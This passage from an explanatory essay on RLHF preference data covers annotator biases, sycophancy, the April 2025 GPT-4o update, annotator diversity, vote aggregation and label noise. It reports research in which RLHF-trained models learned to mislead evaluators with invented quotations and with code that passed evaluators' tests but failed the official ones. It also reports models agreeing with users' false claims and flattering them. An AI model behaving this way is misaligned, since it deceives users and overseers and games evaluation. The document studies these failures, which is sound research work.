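In the first setting, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they hadn't become lazy.

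The reading model had become better at inventing quotations and statistics and at keeping its argument consistent. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people tried. One of its faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests and was easier to recognize as faulty. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less.

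Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise the main objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after inspecting the code. In the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, and the policy received only a short opening piece of it, which wasn't enough to answer 86–88% of the questions. A policy that can't raise q can raise its score only through the other term, which here means sounding persuasive.

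A rerun of the setting with Chatbot Arena votes used a newer model (Llama 3.1), step-by-step reasoning and the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer improved at the expense of correctness. In the programming task, the setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

This objection is serious but not conclusive. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it can't fully explain that pattern.

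The lead researcher on Wen and colleagues' study said that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either, but those judges had other aids. The experiment is best read as a study of what happens when nothing in training can distinguish a true answer from a plausible one. That may well be the case for questions beyond the annotators' expertise, but little can be inferred about ordinary RLHF from the size of the effect.

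### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, most often by agreeing with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user challenged an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Later models are also sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test of seven model families in which, when a user simply stated a wrong opinion, models agreed 63.7% of the time on average.

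Sharma and colleagues tested whether annotators reward responses that match the user's beliefs. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpful part of Anthropic's data using 23 features, such as whether one response was more truthful or more assertive than the other. Using these features, they predicted people's choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

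If two responses were otherwise equal and one had a 56% chance of winning, a small edge of six points, the exact solution at β = 0.1 would produce that response 92% of the time. Real training was less simple. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, praising work because the user liked it and repeating the user's mistakes, but both were already present before it began.

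Sharma and colleagues also used the Claude 2 reward model in a simpler way, sampling up to 32 responses from an earlier model and keeping the highest-scoring one. This reduced sycophancy on two of three measures, though by less than when they added a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input. The reward model therefore scored truthful responses above sycophantic ones in many cases, but not reliably enough to train sycophancy out.

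In another test, the user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 attempts, so the test shows how people respond to unusually persuasive falsehoods.

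Agreement is often right, of course. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the cases by having a model grade both the user's claim and how far each response agreed with it. The grader matched the majority view of three researchers on 92% of 299 test items. Its results for three human-labelled datasets give the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less:

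| | Anthropic helpful-harmless | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that annotators prefer flattery and models learn it. That seems fair for Anthropic's data, where people favoured agreement much more when the user was right. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, because the preference for agreement there was strongest on invalid moral and personal claims. Chatbot Arena's voters are the users themselves and may be judging responses to their own conduct. The annotators in Community Alignment, recruited from five countries to study diverse values, slightly preferred less agreement with such claims.

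Even unbiased annotators could teach a model to agree with users too much. Suppose users are right in 80% of conversations, and annotators choose the agreeing response 90% of the time when the user is right and 10% of the time when the user is wrong. Annotators then choose the agreeing response in 74% of all comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones will learn to reward agreement everywhere.

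Training on preferences isn't the only source of inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile of the user just before the question increased such agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no new training. In a small model, grading instructions that told an LLM judge to emphasize values such as supportiveness raised it by about 3 points, compared with instructions that played those values down.

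### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt within days to limit the damage, and on April 28 began restoring the previous version. It explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

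The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable responses.

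A weighted sum shows how a useful signal can do this. Say the main reward puts an honest response 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and user ratings put the flattering one 2 points ahead. If user ratings have a weight of 0.3, the honest response still leads by 0.4. At a weight of 0.6 it trails by 0.2. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI didn't publish its own.)

User ratings differ from annotators' labels because users rate responses to their own opinions, whereas Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers judged responses to someone else's misconception. Users also usually have no second response to compare, and they choose whether to leave a rating. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction between users and annotators. They accept that optimizing for user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems, and doubt only that Wen and colleagues' experiment is very informative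 about training on annotators' labels.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. But the A/B tests measured much the same approval that the new reward signal had been increasing, so they were poorly suited to revealing the fault. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test specifically for sycophancy and launched anyway. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

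Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when its metrics were good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on checks more weight and offer users an optional early trial phase. It didn't say it would stop using ratings. The company's account is the only detailed one, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

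### Familiar wording

Annotators also seem to like text that sounds familiar, a tendency known as typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that annotators tend to favour the response to which a pretrained model assigns a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct.

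To see its effect on training, let the reward be quality plus a times log π_ref(y|x), where a is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the exact solution from the start gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + a/β) · exp(q/β)

Suppose the reference model produces three equally funny jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With no bias, these probabilities stay the same. With a = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 2 and they become 66%, 24% and 11%. At β = 0.01, the exponent is 11 and the policy produces the first joke 99.6% of the time. Xiao and colleagues attributed the loss of variety to the training objective rather than to bad data. In this example the labels also contribute, and a low β increases their contribution.

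Evidence from trained models mostly fits the view that biases pass from annotators to models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, repeated answers to 40–79% of TruthfulQA questions all had essentially the same meaning. However, developers may want this consistency on factual questions.

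Repetition can also come from the training examples. The same paper reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, involving a lighthouse and a man called Elias, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that models' output after supervised fine-tuning is sometimes more varied than the human texts it should match, so a lack of variety isn't inevitable.

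Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as asking the model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picking one at random according to those probabilities. If this works, the model must still be able to produce the less typical jokes.

### Rater state as a proposed bias

An annotator's condition during the work might also bias their labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. Colleagues who work the same shifts on the same material could develop the same preference, so they would still agree with one another and pass the usual quality checks.

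If a share f of the labels comes from people in this state, and the state changes their probability of choosing the comforting response by δ, the overall probability changes by f · δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. That is a reward gap of only 0.12, but at β = 0.1 it would raise a policy's probability of giving the comforting response from 50% to 77%.

Shared conditions would also make the data look more precise than they are. For groups of n annotators whose judgments have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of annotators is

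N_eff = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With groups of 200 and ρ = 0.1, a thousand people provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured f, δ or ρ, and the evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot responses. They propose an audit that would give models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how soon and how strongly the responses validate the user before suggesting anything practical. They expect rater state to affect mainly the responses to distressing prompts, whereas a general taste for warmth should affect responses to all kinds of prompt.

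The planned pilot uses three stages of Tülu 3 and would test only whether the measurements work. GPT-4o supplied many of that model's preference labels, so a positive result wouldn't be evidence about tired or upset people. To test the hypothesis itself, a developer would need records of who labelled what and when. A direct experiment would show randomly chosen annotators the same pairs before and after a run of disturbing material. This wouldn't be very expensive, but it would need ethical review.

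### Biases and real preferences

Some of these supposed biases may reflect what people want. A longer answer can contain more useful detail, a confident one is easier to act on if it is right, and familiar wording takes less effort to read. Removing every such preference from the labels would replace the annotators' taste with the developer's.

The objection is weakest for factual errors. Wen and colleagues paid their readers $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, so someone who approved a false answer wasn't doing so out of a preference for false answers. The distinction between errors and preferences also applies to agreement with users, since a user with a valid claim has good reason to want it confirmed. When a fact can be checked, a developer can give annotators the source and more time, and see whether they still make the same choice.

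There is no such check for familiar wording, and each preference for it may be genuine. The problem appears only across many conversations. Everyone may prefer the most typical joke to any one alternative, but nobody wants to hear it every time, and comparing two responses doesn't measure the effect of repetition.

Length is the hardest case because the labels look the same whether annotators are rewarding useful detail or length itself. In the opening example, annotators added 0.01 points per word. If less than half of that bonus reflects detail that readers value, response A is still better, and training on the labels makes the model worse. If more than half does, B is better, and a developer who corrects the labels for length will introduce an error.

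## Who the annotators are and how their disagreement is combined

Developers get feedback from four kinds of people, and whether a longer answer is judged better depends partly on whom they ask. Crowdworkers do short tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Contractors, like those who labelled InstructGPT's data, usually pass a screening test and stay longer. Domain experts judge material that other people can't check, and users rate the answers to their own questions.

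A large dataset can still depend on few people. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) count 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators in Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, an average of nearly 1,500 each. Only one person judged each prompt, so researchers can't tell from the data where someone else would have disagreed.

Newer projects recruited more widely. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people £9 an hour, and the typical participant made 19 comparisons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and the typical annotator made 67 comparisons.

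Better pay may well attract more careful people, but neither project can show this because neither varied pay for the same task. Community Alignment's annotators also went through training, attention tests and audits of their written reasons, any of which could have improved the labels. There is better evidence about tools, such as the search engines and chatbots that helped Liu and colleagues' annotators. The suggested effect of distressing work is still a hypothesis.

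Experts can be wrong too. CriticGPT, for example, caught more planted bugs than experienced programmers did. A doctor's training helps in judging a dosage, but it gives the doctor no special authority on how warm the reply should sound.

### Backgrounds, topics and favourite models

Kirk and colleagues wanted to link every rating to a person. Their participants first answered a survey about themselves and about how a chatbot should behave. Most then had six conversations with models from a pool of 21: two on any subject, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something that divided people in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-scoring model continued the conversation. Two of the samples roughly matched the American and British populations by age, ethnicity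 and gender. But everyone spoke English, and the group as a whole was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

People's backgrounds somewhat influenced what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether traits such as age or religion predicted them. After controlling for conversation type, they found that 11% of the links between traits and topics were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

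Still, people from different backgrounds mostly talked about the same subjects. Among small clusters of very similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. One cluster, "Does God exist?", contained seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People scored replies differently even when they had asked the same question, so differences in topic can't explain all the disagreement.

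Favourite models varied by region. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this may be chance, because the order of the top ten models also varied between random samples of 100 people. In the American sample, people chose the most popular model only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, though guessing would give 25%. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 men choose one model for everybody. The men's choice tended to suit other people less well than the choice of 100 people drawn from the whole sample.

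PRISM's models date from 2023, but a much larger study of newer models also found group differences. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns and then compare them. Across 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. The average difference was 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral-medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those over 55.

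Ranks can make such differences look bigger than they are. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a slight change in opinion could move one of them several places. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came first overall on all five qualities that people judged. (All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in careful recruitment.)

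### Differences between groups and within them

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot responses about gender-related subjects. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

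These percentages come from an ordinal regression, which normally expresses effects as odds, so they are probably changes in odds rather than points on the rating scale. If a white participant has a 50% chance of giving a rating above some level, a Black participant with 44% higher odds would have a 59% chance. People within each group also disagreed a good deal. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa, was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group that Ali and colleagues compared.

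Other researchers have measured how much people's backgrounds explain the variation in their ratings. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten datasets of judgements about qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony, and compared them with votes in the 2012 American presidential election. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, studied ratings of harmful prompts, and *iNews* (2025) studied how strongly people reacted to news.

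| Judgment | Variation explained by background and attitudes |
|---|---|
| Ten annotation datasets | at most 10.6% |
| Harmfulness of prompts | 2.3%, or 6.9% with combinations of traits |
| Strength of reaction to news | about 15% |
| Presidential vote | 72% |

The totals include differences between the texts, which makes the annotators' share look smaller. In the dataset with the 10.6% figure, the texts accounted for another 24%, so background explained only about 14% of the remaining variation. Background explained more in *iNews*, which collected unusually detailed personal data, but knowing exactly who gave each rating explained even more. None of the four rows covers choices between two chatbot responses, where the shares could be different.

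A group difference can be real and still reveal little about any one person. Suppose two equally large groups rate a response 45 and 55 on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points inside each. If the gap between the averages is d and the standard deviation is s, group membership explains

(d/2)² / [(d/2)² + s²]

of the variation, which is 3.8% here. A random member of the stricter group would give the higher rating 39% of the time. But a developer who replaced one group with the other would move the average by ten points. And since training sharpens a majority, a response that 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer could appear 88% of the time after training on the first group's labels and 12% after training on the second's (at β = 0.1, with a neutral reference model).

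A developer needs a varied set of annotators, but can't infer individuals' preferences from their demographic group. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained language models to predict annotators' labels on five tasks and found that the models mostly learned the habits of particular people and little about how demographics relate to labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, adds that group effects appear more often on socially charged material than on tasks such as judging word similarity.

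### Evidence that models favour some groups' views

For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the five countries. Participants saw everyday requests with four possible responses. One was balanced, two expressed opposite values, and one was an ordinary response from a Llama model. The researchers took these values from two scales in work on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional to secular and rational values, and the other from "survival" values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression.

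In every country, people's choices spread widely around the balanced middle. The English responses of 21 language models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores. This figure is approximate because GPT-4o classified the models' responses and was right 80–91% of the time on responses with known values. The main analysis also left out cases where people chose the ordinary Llama response, so it may understate how many people are happy with what models already produce.

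The survey doesn't show that human feedback caused this, since it didn't compare models before and after training. Santurkar and colleagues made such a comparison in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using questions from American opinion polls, and found that models tuned on human feedback had moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people. But multiple-choice polls are an unreliable way to measure a model's views. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the order and labels of the options strongly affected the answers, and that models' answers looked close to random when the order was randomized.

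Ali and colleagues tested how the choice of raters affects model behavior by training copies of seven models on different groups' ratings, with equal amounts of data from each group. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between copies trained on white and Black participants' ratings was about the same. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's.

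The experiment shows that who supplies the ratings changes the model, but not that white or liberal annotators produce more emotionally aware models. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and although its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, they reflect a particular standard of emotional awareness. Black participants had rated the same responses as more emotionally aware than white participants did, so the groups evidently used different standards, and GPT-4o-mini's may be closer to the white participants'. To find out whom the change benefits, the researchers would have had to ask members of each group to judge the trained models.

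Diverse annotators can't correct a bias if every response they see has it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but comparing two secular replies can't reveal this difference. Only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples from a model included a response that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses together that represented diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

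Fine-tuning on ordinary samples, even from 21 different models, barely moved a model towards any of the four values. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses won about 70–90% of comparisons with the originals. GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and judged these comparisons, so the test shows that the varied responses made the preferences learnable, but not that people would like the resulting models. Community Alignment uses this method of varying responses and has at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how annotators disagree.

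### One score for two groups

Once a developer has votes from people who disagree, the training method has to combine them. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Sixty per cent of annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the shares of votes are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
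| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A beats both rivals head to head, but a reward model that gives each answer a single score will rank B first. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits the votes as well as it can, each answer's predicted total equals its actual total:

Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j (share of votes for i over j)

A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so B, which has the highest actual total, must get the highest score. If A's score is set to 0, B's is about 0.31 and C's is −1.24. The reward model then predicts that B would beat A in 58% of votes, but A wins 60% of them.

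Without C, A would win. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, puts B ahead of A because everyone prefers B to C, while only 60% prefer A to C. At β = 0.1, with a neutral reference model, the policy would give answer A 98% of the time without C and answer B about 95% of the time with it. A would still win if the pairs that include C came up less than half as often as A against B. The seemingly technical choice of which responses to compare can therefore decide which group gets the answer it prefers.

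There is a case for B winning, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank A last. Adding up wins in this way is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a ranking and tends to favour compromises. A developer might choose that rule on purpose. The problem is that the standard method applies it even when nobody has chosen it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) proved the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", and show that fitting a single score to such data implicitly ranks answers by Borda count. In the example, the hidden context is which group an annotator belongs to. It can also be the instructions annotators were given. In Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, the same answer could win when annotators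 judged helpfulness and lose when they judged harm, and the input to a reward model trained on both halves doesn't include which instruction applied.

### Majority labels and complete votes

Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. In the example, A then beats B and C every time, so it ranks first even though 40% of people like it least. If developers keep every vote, B ranks first instead. Majority labels suit questions with a right answer that most people recognize.

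Ali and colleagues compared several ways of handling disagreement when training models to be less toxic:

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First person's rating only | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority votes suppress minority perspectives. But the amount of data probably explains part of the result. They had 5,475 ratings of 1,761 responses, so using every rating gave about three times as many labels as using one per response. Requiring complete agreement would have left only about 15% of the responses.

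The success of averaging is harder to explain by the number of labels. Averaging gives one label per response, as taking the first person's rating does, but it worked much better and nearly matched the full set. An average hides minority opinions almost as much as a majority vote does, so the experiment is good evidence for using several people's ratings but weaker evidence that minority opinions made the difference. The experiment measured toxicity as scored by GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't show whether the people who had disagreed were happier with the trained model.

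Training on every annotator's label doesn't stop a reward model from being too decisive about disputed pairs either, as *Diverging Preferences* found.

### Score distributions and group objectives

A reward model can predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. For example, an answer might get 2 points from each person who ranks it first, 1 from each who ranks it second and 0 from everyone else. Answer A gets 2 points from 60% of people and 0 from 40%. Answer B gets 1 point from 60% and 2 from 40%. The distributions clearly show that A divides people and B doesn't.

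In *Diverging Preferences*, such a model scored 0.16 higher at identifying disputed pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could use it to find prompts on which the assistant should ask a question or offer several views.

Even with a distribution, someone still has to choose a rule for picking the answer. B has the higher average (1.4 against 1.2) and the better worst case (1 against 0), but A has the higher median (2 against 1). The spread also doesn't show whether people disagree because they hold firm opinions or because they clicked at random.

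If a developer knows the groups, training can protect whichever group is worst off. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proposed an objective of this kind in *MaxMin-RLHF*:

maximize over policies π: the minimum over groups g of E[r_g(x, y)]

where r_g is a reward model for group g. With the same points, a policy that gives A with probability p and B otherwise earns 1 + p from the larger group and 2(1 − p) from the smaller. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/3. The policy should therefore give A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, which earns 1.33 points from both groups. In tests with artificially constructed groups, Chakraborty and colleagues reported that the method served minorities better without making the majority worse off.

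This calculation doesn't use the sizes of the groups. If the second group were 1% of people instead of 40%, the policy would be the same, and 99% of people would get their second choice most of the time. The method also assumes that a point means as much to one group as to the other, which preference labels can't establish. And it needs groups whose members want similar things, but members of the same demographic group often don't. Grouping people by their past choices would avoid stereotypes but require many labels from each person.

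### Personalization

In the example, personalization would give A to the 60% who prefer it and B to everyone else, so all of them would get their first choice. This assumes that people's preferences are stable, which Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check first.

Describing a person's background to a model does little to help it predict that person's labels. When Hu and Collier added annotators' backgrounds to the prompt, GPT-4's predictions explained slightly less of the variation in the labels on three of four datasets and slightly more on the fourth, which was about irony.

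Individual records work better. Li, Mire and colleagues adapted safety models to individual people's harm ratings, which improved predictions across the models and methods they tried, although considerable error remained. Chen and colleagues used a form of DPO to train a separate small add-on for each annotator. The chosen response was that annotator's own label and explanation, and the rejected one was another annotator's, which could be just as valid. The trained models imitated each person more recognizably than models given examples in the prompt or those that had only learned to copy the annotator's responses. The study had only four annotators per dataset, so the result may not carry over to millions of users.

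A record also has to be long enough. A person in PRISM typically made 19 comparisons. If they chose the shorter response in about half of them, the margin of error on that share is about 22 percentage points either way. With Community Alignment's 67 comparisons, it is about 12 points. A model can narrow the margin by using data from similar people, but it then relies on groups again.

Even a perfect prediction of someone's preferences may be a bad guide to how a model should treat them. Kirk and colleagues mention people who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence of harm, and people whose preferences conflict with the interests of others. Personalization can also encourage flattery, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they gave models a matching profile of the user.

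### Public principles and shared standards

Some decisions have to apply to everyone, such as which requests a model refuses. For these, a developer can ask the public to choose principles instead of judging individual answers. The hope is that people agree more about principles than about answers, but PRISM's survey supports this only in part. Participants rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided over whether a model should align with their values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Their survey ratings were also only weakly related to what they valued in later conversations.

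The best-known trial is Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI of 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public's list was roughly as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

Participants in that trial voted on short statements without debating them. Kirk and colleagues point out that group deliberation may lead to different results from asking people one at a time, so the trial is limited evidence about deliberation. A list of principles also doesn't settle how the model applying it resolves conflicts between them. To give people a say in that, a public process would have to cover priorities as well as principles.

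There is also a case for not averaging preferences at all on some questions. If most people preferred a confident but wrong answer about a medicine, few would think a developer should train a model to give it. We expect pharmacists to follow professional standards whatever their customers prefer, and many people would accept standards of accuracy or privacy even when they would like an exception for themselves. A written standard is also easier to challenge than a reward model, because critics can object to a particular line but can't identify where averaging a million clicks overrode a minority's preferences.

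Someone still has to write the standard. Ali and colleagues warn that principles fixed in advance can impose a narrow set of values, and a small group of experts or developers may share blind spots, just as 115 annotators can. Shared standards are most convincing where there is a fact to get right or a third party to protect. They don't settle whether the grieving user should hear about faith. A model can ask that user, but if it has to reply without asking, its developer must again choose between A and B.

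## Correcting noisy labels in the data or in the loss

Some labels are mistakes, caused by anything from careless clicks to unclear instructions, but every rule for combining votes assumes that people meant the votes they cast. A developer can look for the mistakes and clean the dataset before training, or leave the data alone and use a training loss that allows for errors.

### Random flips

Suppose annotators click the wrong response in a fraction ε of comparisons, whatever the responses contain. If a share p of them really prefers response A, the share of labels for A is

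(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

The left side adds A's supporters who click correctly to B's supporters who click wrongly. The right side shows that flips shrink each share's distance from one half by the same factor. At ε = 0.2, a 90% preference appears in the data as 74%, and the reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

A still gets the higher reward as long as ε is below one half. At one half the labels are random, and above it the reward model learns the reverse preference. Below one half, the noise may hardly change the policy. At β = 0.1 with a neutral reference model, a reward gap of 1.05 still makes the policy choose A more than 99.99% of the time. But the reward model loses information about large differences. Even if everyone prefers A, A gets only 80% of the labels, which gives a gap of 1.39, so a disastrous alternative scores only a little lower than a merely weaker one.

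Flips also make each label less informative. They shrink the preference probability's distance from one half by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels for the same precision, which is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment where 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The trend found with noiseless labels persisted, but the fit was slightly looser, perhaps because averaging out the noise takes more samples. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Im and Li that also suggests moderate noise doesn't have to prevent learning if the data are well structured.

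### Flips that depend on the responses

Real labeling errors are rarely this symmetric. Suppose A is short and right, B is long and wrong, and 70% of annotators would prefer A if they read both carefully. When rushed, the annotators who would prefer A click B 40% of the time because it looks more thorough, while those who would prefer B click A 10% of the time. A then gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 45% of the labels and loses, even though both groups usually click the response they prefer. If labels had been flipped at random at the same overall rate of 31%, A would still have won with 58%.

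Uneven label flips can also change the ranking of responses that annotators never compare directly. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, but the pair is hard to read and 30% of its labels are flipped at random. A then gets 66% of the labels, which gives it a reward gap over B of 0.66 in log-odds. If 75% of people prefer C to B and none of those labels are flipped, C's gap over B is 1.10, so the reward model ranks C above A.

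*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human comparisons contradicted the programmed reward in 55% and 60% of cases on two robot-control datasets, which is worse than chance. If the programmed reward was the right standard, collecting more such labels would only make a model more certain of the wrong order. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each pair's label was flipped, based on the pair's content and how the two responses relate. People who corrupt feedback deliberately can choose which labels to flip, so a method that assumes random errors offers little protection against them.

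### Finding suspect labels

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, built PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They fall into four families:

- An LLM judge, here GPT-4o, scores both responses and flags the pair if the rejected one scores higher.
- The reward-gap method trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and averages their scores. It flags the 10–40% of pairs in which the chosen response leads by least or trails by most.
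- A committee of six public reward models votes, and flags a pair if all of them, or more than half, prefer the rejected response.
- Heuristics use the semantic tags or instruction-following difficulty scores described earlier. Most of these select useful examples without checking which response is better.

The reward-gap method can find labeling errors even with models trained on those errors, because random mistakes follow no pattern. The models learn the pattern in the correct labels, so their predictions conflict with the incorrect ones. If most annotators make the same mistake, the models learn that mistake instead, and the method flags the correct labels.

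A developer then has to decide whether to remove a flagged pair or flip its label. Suppose 60 of 100 flagged labels are wrong and 40 are right. Keeping them leaves 20 more wrong labels than right ones, removing them leaves none of either, and flipping them leaves 20 more right than wrong. By this measure, flipping is best whenever more than half of the flagged labels are wrong.

The count treats every pair as having a correct ranking. If both responses are burglary plans, flipping the label only makes the other plan the chosen response. *PLC-DPO* (2026) similarly distinguishes pairs whose labels need reversing from pairs that should be treated as having no preferred response.

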